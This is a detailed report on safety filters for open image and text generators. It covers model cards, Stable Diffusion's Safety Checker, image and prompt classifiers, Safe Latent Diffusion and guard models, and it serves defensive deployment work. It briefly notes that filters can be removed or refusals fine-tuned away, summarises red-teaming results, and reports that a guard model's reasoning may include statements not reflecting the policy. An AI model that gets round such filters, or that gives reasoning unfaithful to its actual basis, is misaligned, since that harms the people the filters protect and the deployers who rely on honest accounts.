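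Developers wrote mainly about things they could observe in the model. Bias and toxic output made up 44% of the risks in cards but 27% of the incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of the risks in cards but 24% of the incidents. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks in cards, but 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of the incidents. Most of the malicious incidents involved fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A relevant entry from the model cards was that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", so deployers would have to infer how those faces could be misused.

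The incident database is an imperfect standard for judging the cards, however. Journalists report sudden and striking harms more readily than slow ones, which may be why social, economic and environmental damage makes up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the incidents. Some incidents have little to do with the kind of model people download from Hugging Face, such as the one in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray. The comparison also counted all 37,401 mentions of risks in cards, including copies, so a paragraph about bias was counted again in every card that copied it. The real gap on malicious use could be quite a bit smaller or larger than the reported 4% against 22%.

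Still, developers may well underreport misuse, because they can discover bias and errors by running the model but have to imagine how someone might misuse it. They may be starting to report more of it, since the share of malicious use in the catalogue rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024, although only to 4%. The gap matters because preventing misuse is much of a safety filter's purpose. A deployer who relied on typical cards to decide what to block would read a lot about bias and errors, which a filter for sexual images can't fix, and very little about fake pictures of real people.

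### Whether short cards suit minor models

These figures may matter less than they seem to, because many models on hubs like Hugging Face are experiments or compressed copies of better-known models, and a rarely downloaded file doesn't need a page of risk analysis. Even in 2022, models with cards accounted for nine-tenths of downloads. Popular models also tend to have longer cards. Wu and colleagues compared 66,909 models and found that the median card had 451 words in the most-downloaded tenth and about 230 to 240 words among unpopular models.

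Even many of the most popular models lack thorough cards. In 2022, 61 of the 100 most-downloaded cards had no limitations section. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reported that SpanBERT, a language model with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no card when it was the ninth most-downloaded model on the site. In January 2026, about a quarter of the top 500 models had no safety keyword in their documentation.

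Among those 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Chae and colleagues found many such words in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between 20 cards from Hugging Face's top 100 and 30 from models further down the list, though with only 50 cards they could easily have missed a modest difference.

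These results are compatible with the finding that popular models have longer cards. Popularity seems to separate serious releases from neglected ones, but it makes little difference among the serious releases. For those, the information a deployer gets depends largely on the habits of the company that wrote the card.

The reply also assumes that minor models pose little risk, but a LoRA that produces nude pictures of one real woman can do her serious harm with a dozen downloads. A short card would be fine for a compressed copy if it linked to the original model's card, but at most 1,465 of the 64,116 cards with risk sections did this. If someone has fine-tuned the safeguards out of a model, the original's card no longer describes it.

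### What readers do with a card

Mitchell and colleagues hoped people would compare models on ethical grounds as well as accuracy. They also thought developers might have a reason to write good model cards, because the cards would help users find the best model for their purpose. Few studies have tested either idea.

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

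The results were mixed. For the 16 models given cards in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. For the 26 models given cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in this larger batch, but that isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within about three weeks of both uploads and the controls were measured over the same holiday. A good card may well raise downloads, but this experiment can't establish by how much.

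Downloads are also a poor measure of whether anyone understood the risks. They include automatic retrievals by software, and a new card might attract people simply because its instructions are clearer. A frank risk section should deter some people, and the resulting drop in downloads would have looked like a failure in this experiment.

The most direct evidence on risk sections comes from *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a study by many of the researchers who produced the risk catalogue. Its 115 participants were developers, designers and media professionals. They first read short descriptions of two models and chose one for a task, such as describing photographs for a news website. They then read about a real failure of a similar system and risk information about both models, and could change their choice. Each participant did this twice with different models, once with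 the risk sections of the original cards and once with a fuller report that the researchers' software had compiled from other cards and past incidents.

With the original cards, 76% of developers and 62% of designers changed their minds. With the fuller reports, 82% and 70% did, a difference of about two developers out of 38 and three designers out of 40. The study's design limits what can be concluded from these surprisingly high rates. The researchers gave people the risk information and told them to read it, so the study can't show whether a busy developer would open it unprompted. Everyone also read about an incident, such as an image system that labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and that alone may have made many of them switch. The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no clear right choice, so a switch wasn't necessarily an improvement.

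People's explanations for their choices are somewhat better evidence. After reading the fuller reports, developers and designers identified more risks and made better arguments about the tradeoffs, although three of the researchers scored the explanations. Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice after reading about the risks in either format.

The 12 engineers interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* generally found popularity the most helpful of the conventional signals for choosing a model, because many downloads suggested that other people trusted it. Among the top 500 models, though, choosing by popularity would hardly help engineers find better safety documentation. Ten of the interviewees complained about missing details, such as datasets, licences and robustness, while only three brought up security or privacy risks.

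Readers can also misunderstand a card. One participant in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought "bias" meant overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely, rather than discrimination. A deployer who made the same mistake might respond to a warning about unfair treatment of some groups by checking the training procedure.

None of these experiments and interviews followed a deployer from reading a card to setting a filter. A better risk section plausibly leads to a better-configured filter, but this is still a guess.

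## Building a filter for an image generator

A deployer who gets no help from a model card can sometimes read the filter's code instead. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker has a nearly blank card, but its decision-making code is public and only 137 lines long.

### How the Safety Checker reaches a decision

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector. A vector is a long list of numbers, which one can imagine as an arrow. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures so that the arrow for a picture points in nearly the same direction as the arrow for a text describing it. A program can therefore measure how well a word fits a picture, usually by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

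The code that Hugging Face publishes works in four steps:

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector.
2. The program compares this vector with three stored vectors for "special care" concepts. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the program sets a number called the adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0.
3. The program compares the picture with 17 other stored vectors, one for each forbidden concept. Each concept has its own threshold, which natolambert described as "hand-engineered".
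4. The program blocks the picture if, for any of the 17 concepts, cos(image, concept) − threshold + adjustment is above 0.

Here is the calculation for an invented beach photograph and three of the concepts. The similarities and thresholds are made up, but the adjustment is the real one.

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score with no adjustment | Score with 0.01 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
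| A | 0.187 | 0.200 | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| B | 0.206 | 0.210 | −0.004 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.190 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

If the photograph matches no special-care concept, all three scores are negative and the user sees the picture. Suppose instead that its similarity to a special-care concept is 0.224, above that concept's threshold of 0.215. The program then adds 0.01 to every score, which raises concept B's score above 0, and the user gets a black square. Matching all three special-care concepts has the same effect as matching one, and a match changes the outcome only for pictures that were already within about 0.01 of a threshold.

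According to a comment in the code, deployers can raise the starting adjustment to make the filter stronger, but this also blocks more harmless images. A special-care match, however, resets the adjustment to 0.01. If a deployer had raised it to 0.05, images that match a special-care concept would face a looser test than all the others, which is the opposite of what the designers intended. To avoid this, the deployer has to raise both numbers. The same file has a second version of the check for ONNX, another format for running models, in which the starting adjustment affects only the special-care comparison and not the comparison with the 17 concepts.

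### What the Safety Checker covers and how often it errs

The code stores the concepts only as vectors, so a reader can't tell from it what the filter blocks. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex. The three special-care concepts stand for depictions of children, so the filter applies a stricter nudity test to them.

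The filter therefore does nothing about violence, gore or fake pictures of real people in embarrassing situations. It doesn't stop violent pictures of children either, because matching a special-care concept only makes the filter stricter about the sexual concepts. Rando and colleagues concluded that the filter was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards.

*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) shows the effect of this narrow coverage. Across seven kinds of harm, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images 27% of the time with no defence and 21% of the time with the Safety Checker. The checker reduced the rate from 23% to 8% for sexual content, but only from 32% to 28% for violence and from 23% to 22% for illegal activity. The small drop for violence is probably due to the checker blocking violent pictures that also contained nudity.

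The Safety Checker did worse on a harder set of images. For *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), Quaye, Parrish and colleagues ran a public competition to find harmless-seeming prompts that led to harmful pictures. Five trained raters judged each of the roughly 1,500 submissions. The filter flagged 40% of the images that people judged unsafe and about 4% of those they judged safe.

Many of the images were violent or racist, which the filter was never meant to catch, but that can't fully explain the 40%. At least three of the five raters marked 769 of the images as sexually explicit, while the filter correctly flagged only about 430 images of any kind. Even if all of those were sexual, it caught at most about 56% of the sexual images. The competition used generators that already had some safety filtering, so the easiest images to catch may never have reached the participants. A deployer using the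 filter on ordinary requests would probably see a better rate, perhaps closer to the two-thirds reduction in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, though people who try to evade a filter of any kind often succeed.

Its false positives are sometimes strange. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, describes getting a black square after asking for a picture of dolphins. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight of them although none was explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman, it blocked nothing. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts, though nobody intended this. Fifteen pictures are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the filter can treat one person's image differently from other people's,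 so a deployer could miss the problem by testing pictures of only a few people.

The 4% false positive rate also depends on which harmless pictures are tested. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on a different safety method, rejected the Safety Checker as a measuring tool because of its "high false positive rate". That method often turns a nude into a person in a bikini, so its output contains many pictures close to what the filter is meant to block. A shop selling swimwear would have the same problem with its pictures.

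### The dispute over the hidden concepts

The people who released the filter gave two different reasons for hiding its concepts. In a note in Stable Diffusion's README, they cited reverse engineering. When Rando and colleagues sent their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had brought the model to Hugging Face, the developers replied that secrecy minimized users' exposure to explicit content, and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

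Rando and colleagues accepted that hiding the list to spare users explicit words was a valid aim, but thought the harms were greater. A deployer who didn't know that the filter ignored violence had no reason to add a second filter for it. They also cited the old computer security principle that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. A hidden list can also be used for censorship, since nobody outside would know if the owner added a political topic.

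The explicitness of the terms seems a weak reason for not documenting what the filter blocks, because the developers could have written "17 terms for nudity and sex; nothing on violence" without offending anyone.

Preventing reverse engineering is a more serious argument for secrecy in general, but it suits a company that runs its own filter better than it suits an open release. Someone who wants unfiltered pictures from a downloaded model can remove the whole filter with a small edit, without studying the concepts. The concepts didn't stay secret anyway. The researchers recovered some, and a plain list of them was in a public code repository belonging to LAION, the group that collected Stable Diffusion's training data. No other page linked to the list, and Stable Diffusion's developers hadn't mentioned it when people asked about the concepts. Hiding it mostly kept information from deployers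 who were using the filter as intended.

The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, so researchers with early access had very little time to test it. Rando and colleagues suggested that cleaning the training data was probably much more effective than any output filter. Later evidence is mixed. Data cleaning is harder to undo, but it was less effective than the filter in the comparison in *Beyond the Safety Tax*. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered sexual images out of its training data, yet version 2.1 still produced unsafe images for 15% of sexual requests, compared with 8% for version 1.4 with the Safety Checker.

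### Checking the prompt

A prompt classifier checks the request before the generator starts, so a blocked request uses almost no compute. However, the words in a prompt often don't reveal what the picture will contain. For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion and that seemed likely to produce offensive images. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet 39% of the resulting pictures were inappropriate.

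*Adversarial Nibbler* tested several prompt classifiers on its submissions. The figures below follow from its counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

| Prompt classifier | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, built to score online comments | Under 1% | 0% |
| A group of five private classifiers | 31% | 16% |
| An open classifier trained on Reddit posts | 61% | 48% |

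None of these is a good filter on its own. The open classifier caught the most, but a website using it would have refused almost half of the acceptable prompts. The contest rewarded prompts that looked innocent, so these figures are close to the worst case. A prompt classifier would do better against people who ask openly for forbidden images. Perspective's result also shows the danger of using a tool made for another job, since it scores insults and threats, and a request for a forbidden image can be polite.

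According to *InGuard* (2026), developers often build the classifiers that screen prompts on small text models separate from the one inside the generator. The filter and the generator may therefore interpret the same prompt differently, and a prompt that the filter classifies as harmless may produce a harmful image.

### Trained image classifiers

Another option is to replace the Safety Checker with a classifier that someone has trained on labelled pictures. The open ones differ a lot in what they cover:

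- NudeNet finds body parts in a picture and gives each detection a confidence score. A deployer can decide which body parts count and how confident the detection must be. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.6.
- Q16 covers a wider range of offensive images. It compares pictures with stored vectors in CLIP, much as the Safety Checker does, but those vectors come from training on pictures that Americans had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. The training pictures included very little nudity, so Q16 is poor at detecting it.
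- ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter model from Google that takes written instructions along with the picture.

NudeNet and Q16 complement each other, so researchers often run both and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. This misses fewer unsafe pictures but combines their false positives. Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable images and put its false positive rate at roughly 9%.

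*KidsNanny* (2026), which proposes a moderation system for children's products, tested six of the newer open classifiers on 1,054 images. ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 score of 76.7%, although its developers had reported 64.2% on the sexual part of a benchmark called UnsafeBench. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the filter flags. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 76.7% would mean that the filter missed about 23% of sexual images, and 64.2% would mean that it missed about 36%. *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images may explain the gap. A deployer can change the threshold and the instructions, so the same classifier may perform considerably better or worse depending on how the deployer sets it up.

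A private system in *Adversarial Nibbler* did much better on sexual images. Quaye and colleagues ran seven closed image classifiers together, which caught 86% of the unsafe images and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. They caught over 99% of the sexual images but only 59% of the violent ones. The rates for stereotypes and hate symbols were 24% and 30%, though these figures are very rough because the groups had only 21 and 12 images. Nudity seems easier to detect. Whether a picture is hateful may depend on a caption, a gesture or the history of a symbol, and the human raters often disagreed about it too. A majority of raters confirmed the stereotyping label for only three of the 407 images that participants had given it.

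Published scores should be read carefully because researchers often use the same classifiers to build safety methods and to grade them. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that using NudeNet for both creates a circular dependency, and adds other models as judges. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared violence scores from Q16 and OpenAI's GPT-4o across many models and settings and found a correlation of 0.943, where 1 is perfect. This suggests the two would rank safety methods in much the same order. It is weaker evidence about a filter, which has to be right about individual images, because two judges can agree closely on averages and still disagree about many images.

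Classifiers trained on photographs may also need further training before they work well on generated images, according to *InGuard*. Most of them run only after the image is complete, so the deployer spends compute generating images that the filter then discards. *InGuard* describes a newer system, FlowGuard, which inspects the partly generated image and stops generation early if the image is becoming unsafe.

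### Outside moderation services

Some developers use another company's classifier. Ideogram, a Canadian-founded start-up, released the weights of its image generator Ideogram 4 in June 2026. Ideogram's *Safety*, a document published with the code, says the company first filtered sexual and similar material out of the training data and then trained the model further to make it less likely to produce such pictures. During use, the code sends each prompt to Hive, a content moderation company, before generating a picture. It then sends Hive the picture, and it rejects any prompt or picture that Hive flags.

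Screening only happens if the user has signed up with Hive and supplied two keys, one for text and one for images. Without them, the model runs unfiltered. Ideogram calls this an unsupported way to deploy the model and expects anyone who hosts it to use the Hive filters or something at least as strong. But the first command in the model card from Ideogram (2026) includes no Hive keys, so someone who copies only that command will run the model without a filter. The filtered version appears further down.

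People who use the Diffusers library have to do even more themselves. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* lists the parts of the Diffusers version, including the text encoder and the networks that form the picture, and none of them is a filter. Ideogram's filters are probably much better than the Safety Checker when they run, but turning them on takes effort, while Diffusers ran the Safety Checker by default.

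Ideogram (2026) tries to close this gap with its licence, which it last updated on the day of the release. Users must provide content filters suited to their purpose and may not remove or deactivate the company's own safety measures. It isn't clear whether leaving out a key counts as deactivating a filter. The calls to Hive are in the inference code, which Ideogram releases under the Apache 2.0 licence, so people are free to modify that code even though the terms for the weights are stricter.

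An outside service can be more accurate than a free download. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The Safety Checker agreed with their final labels on 59.0% of the images, an open classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a hosted service, Moderation API, on 89.2%. These figures count missed unsafe images and wrongly flagged safe ones together, so a deployer can't tell from them how many harmless images the service would block. They also don't apply to Hive. Ideogram's document gives no error rates for Hive and doesn't list the "unsafe categories", so a deployer has much the same questions about it as about the Safety Checker in 2022.

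A service may also be unavailable, change its categories or raise its prices, and the deployer has to decide what the product does when it gets no answer. The sample code in OpenAI's *Moderation* checks the input and output results for errors and stops the program if it finds one. A careless deployer might write code that treats an error as "not flagged" and shows the picture. General-purpose models have a similar problem when people use them as judges. GPT-4o refused to score some of the unsafe images in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, and the researchers counted every refusal as a sign that the image was unsafe, which is a sensible rule for a filter too.

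The expense is probably minor for most businesses. Runware, which sells online access to image generators, warns customers that its optional content check slows generation and adds a small charge. Privacy may matter more. Many people download a model to keep their prompts and pictures on their own computers, and a service like Hive has to receive both. Ideogram 4 already sends prompts to the company's servers by default to expand short requests into detailed descriptions, but pictures of customers in a try-on app are more sensitive.

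### Steering the picture instead of blocking it

When any of the filters described so far blocks a picture, the user gets nothing. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced, instead changes the picture while the model is making it. It runs at the time of use, needs no further training, and can be set to different strengths, so a deployer would choose between it and those filters, even though it isn't strictly a separate filter.

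A diffusion model starts with random noise. At each step it predicts which part of the current picture is noise and subtracts a little of it. To follow a prompt, it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and moves in the direction of the difference. If z is the noisy picture, p the prompt, ε the prediction and s a number that sets how closely to follow the prompt, the model uses

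ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a text S that lists unwanted things. The default text has 20 terms, including violence, nudity, weapons and theft. The model then uses

ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The extra term γ pushes the picture away from anything on the unwanted list. The factor μ sets the strength of the push and is zero in the parts of the picture's internal representation where the prompt isn't leading towards anything on the list, so a harmless picture should change very little. The method can also start pushing only after some steps, which keeps the overall composition and changes only details.

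Schramowski and colleagues suggest four strength settings. They tested each setting by generating ten pictures for each of their 4,703 prompts and counting those that Q16 or NudeNet flagged. The last column gives FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better).

| Strength | Steps before steering begins | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
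| Off | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The weak setting removes superficial blood but may leave nudity in an oil painting, which could suit an adult artist. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings tend to use something more like a dress. The researchers think most of the remaining 9% at the maximum setting are probably harmless pictures that Q16 wrongly flagged. They still recommend adding the Safety Checker to products used by children.

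They also report that steering doesn't reduce quality, which slightly overstates their results. FID got worse with each increase in steering strength. Paid raters who compared pictures with and without steering judged the steered one equal or better about 63% of the time and preferred the original about 37% of the time. The loss looks small, though a deployer who sells pictures might still notice it.

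*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) found that Safe Latent Diffusion reduced unsafe images from 27% to 12% overall, a much larger drop than the Safety Checker achieved, because it worked on a broader range of content. The Safety Checker did slightly better on sexual content, with 8% of images unsafe compared with 10% for Safe Latent Diffusion. For violence, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the rate to 14%, and the Safety Checker only to 28%. SafePatch, the new method the paper proposes, reached 7% overall, though developers' tests of their own methods usually favour those methods.

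Steering can reduce a model's tendency to produce nude pictures of some nationalities more than others, while blocking can leave people who ask for those nationalities with fewer pictures. When Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of bodies from 50 countries, over 75% of the pictures for Japan were nude, compared with an average of 35%. A perfect nudity filter would have replaced most of the pictures for Japan with black squares. Steering at the strong setting reduced nudity to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average, so people got usable pictures, though some of the bias remained.

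The method works only because the model has learned what the unwanted material looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data, which conflicts with the advice to clean the data as thoroughly as possible. Their results don't fully resolve this conflict. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had removed sexual images from its training data. With maximum steering, 5% of its images for sexual prompts were inappropriate, compared with 6% for version 1.4. Across all kinds of harm, the figures were 10% and 9%. Data cleaning and steering therefore seem compatible, at least when the cleaning is incomplete.

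The list of unwanted things is ordinary text that a deployer can read and edit, unlike the Safety Checker's vectors. Schramowski and colleagues recognized that someone could use the technique for censorship, and urged everyone who uses it to state openly what they suppress.

### Choosing a filter

No single test has compared all these options on the same images. The figures in this table come from different sets of images, so they can't be ranked directly.

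| Method | Coverage | Measured performance | Cost | Needs an outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Checker | Nudity and sex | Agreed with people on 59% of images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | Very low | No |
| Prompt classifier | Whatever the words reveal | Flagged from under 1% to 61% of unsafe prompts in *Adversarial Nibbler* | Very low, and saves the cost of blocked pictures | Only if hosted |
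| Trained image classifier | Depends on its training labels | F1 of 64% or 77% for ShieldGemma 2 | Higher for large models | No |
| Moderation service | Set by the provider | 89% agreement for the one in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | A fee and a delay for each check | Yes |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Anything on an editable list | Cut unsafe images from 27% to 12% in *Beyond the Safety Tax* | About half as much computing again, for the third prediction | No |

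Combining several of these filters seems wise for most public websites. A prompt classifier can block explicit requests for forbidden content using little compute, and an image classifier can catch some of what gets through. However, combining filters also produces more false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%.

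How much that matters depends on the product. The try-on studio sells coats, so its customers don't need pictures with nudity. It can run NudeNet with a low threshold, accept that the filter will block a few harmless pictures, and offer the customer another attempt. Steering would suit the studio less well, because redrawing clothing without notice could misrepresent the coat. A site for artists, however, can't block nudity without annoying its users, and it may care more about gore or hate symbols, for which the open classifiers are weaker and less thoroughly tested.

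The artists' site also can't use any of these methods to check whether the person in a picture agreed to it, and a better classifier wouldn't help. This hardly matters for the coat studio, since blocking all nudity also blocks fake nudes of real people. A site that allows nudes would have to protect those people in some other way, such as refusing uploaded photographs of faces or checking who uploads them.

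## Building a filter for a text generator

Text filters have an advantage over image filters because a language model can do the filtering and take context, and even written rules, into account. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response is allowed. Most of the guards below are open-weight, so they avoid the privacy problem of an outside moderation service.

### Where a guard model goes

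A chatbot's deployer can use a guard model as an input filter, an output filter or both. An output filter usually needs the user's message too, because "about 20 minutes" might answer a question about boiling potatoes or one about how fast a poison works. The model returns a label such as "unsafe", a category such as "self-harm", a score, or a combination of these. The deployer's code then shows the reply, replaces it with a standard refusal or passes the case to a person.

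Developers disagree about how strictly to filter prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, contrasts two approaches. "Trust-but-verify" lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the generator will answer them safely, while "prevent-at-source" blocks them even if the answer would have been harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard that checks only prompts, so it can miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. Such answers are more likely when someone has fine-tuned the generator to remove its refusals.

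### Guards with a fixed list of harms

Most current guards follow the design of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes this design as a language model that receives a list of harms along with the conversation and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Llama Guard 3 has versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion.

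Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) released in September 2025, comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It has nine categories:

- violence
- non-violent illegal acts
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks, meaning attempts to override the generator's instructions (prompts only)

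Some of these categories are broader than a deployer might expect. "Unethical acts" includes offensive language as well as hate speech, and "politically sensitive topics" covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. The operator of a satirical website might not want to block either.

The Qwen Team trained the guard on 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Larger Qwen models labelled many of them by vote. The guard supports 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some deployers would allow and others wouldn't. To find such content, the team split the training data in half and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the examples on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". A deployer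 can treat this label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

Several other families use the same basic design. Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. IBM's Granite Guardian has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters and comes with its training data, which other developers have reused. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announces a newer model with 3 billion parameters that handles images as well as text.

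Fixed-category guards can fail badly when a deployer's rules differ from the ones they learned. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested several on PolicyGuardBench, a policy-compliance benchmark. Llama Guard 3 was right 42% of the time and Llama Guard 2 58%. Their F1 scores suggest that neither was really applying the policies. Llama Guard 3's results almost exactly match those of a model that flags everything, and Llama Guard 2's match those of one that flags nothing.

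### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display a reply as they produce it, but most open guard models are designed to judge a complete one. The deployer must either make the user wait or risk showing unsafe text and then deleting it. Running an ordinary guard repeatedly as the reply grows is possible but wasteful. Suppose a reply is 320 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the guard checks it every 32 tokens. If the guard rereads the whole reply so far each time, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the reply.

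Qwen3Guard has a separate version, Stream, that classifies each token as it arrives without reprocessing the earlier ones. It flags a reply only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so that one odd result doesn't interrupt the conversation. The Qwen Team tested it on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. Stream's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of the replies.

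The team puts the average loss of accuracy at about two points compared with the ordinary version. But on multilingual prompts from the RTP-LX benchmark, the smallest model's average F1 fell from 74.8% to 64.4%.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking output one sentence at a time instead of token by token. The generator writes the next sentence while the guard checks the text so far, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This requires far fewer checks and lets the guard evaluate complete sentences.

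### Guards that read the deployer's policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives two examples of rules that a standard list of harms is unlikely to contain: a gaming forum may want to find posts about cheating, and a review site may want to find fake reviews. With a traditional classifier, the deployer would have to collect thousands of labelled examples and retrain it whenever the rules changed. The classifier is not given the rules and has to infer them from the examples.

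OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b, both fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. The deployer writes the policy in ordinary language and can change the rules by editing that text. The model receives the policy with each item to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict.

The deployer can read the model's reasoning to help find out why it blocked something, but the reasoning isn't a fully reliable explanation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy in use.

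OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A deployer can include several policies at once, but each addition makes the model slightly less accurate.

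### One post under two policies

Suppose someone writes: "The aimbot from that server still works in ranked. Switch it on after round two and nobody notices." An aimbot is software that aims a player's weapon automatically. Here are two invented policies, much shorter than real ones, and the verdict each requires.

| Part | Forum for a shooting game | General chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the post breaks the cheating policy, otherwise 0 | Return 1 if the post breaks the hacking policy, otherwise 0 |
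| Definition | A cheat is software that gives a player an advantage the game forbids | Hacking is entering an account, device or network without the owner's permission |
| Violates | Recommending a cheat, or explaining how to avoid detection | Offering tools or instructions for hacking |
| Does not violate | Reporting a cheater | Breaking a game's rules on one's own computer |
| Example of a violation | "This wallhack is undetected, link in my profile" | "This resets anyone's email password" |
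| Example of an allowed post | "I reported a guy with an aimbot" | "I found a glitch that gives infinite gold" |
| Correct verdict | 1, because the post recommends a cheat and explains how to hide it | 0, because nobody enters anyone else's account or device |

A guard with fixed categories would classify the post the same way for both sites. Qwen3Guard's closest categories are non-violent illegal acts and unethical acts, and it isn't obvious whether the post belongs in either.

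The forum's policy still doesn't address a moderator who quotes the post to warn people against it. The forbidden advice appears in the text, but the moderator isn't recommending it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often get cases like this wrong by matching key words without checking who made a statement or whether the speaker rejected it. The forum could add a quoted warning to its examples of allowed posts.

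### Accuracy on ordinary harms

Many published comparisons of guards come from companies that sell or release them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran an independent comparison in *BELLS-O*. Their prompt test has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Their response test has 1,000 harmful replies and 300 harmless ones. The table gives results for some of the guards and for gpt-oss-120b, a general model that they simply asked whether each item was harmful.

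| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful replies caught | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.19 |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 |
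| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 |
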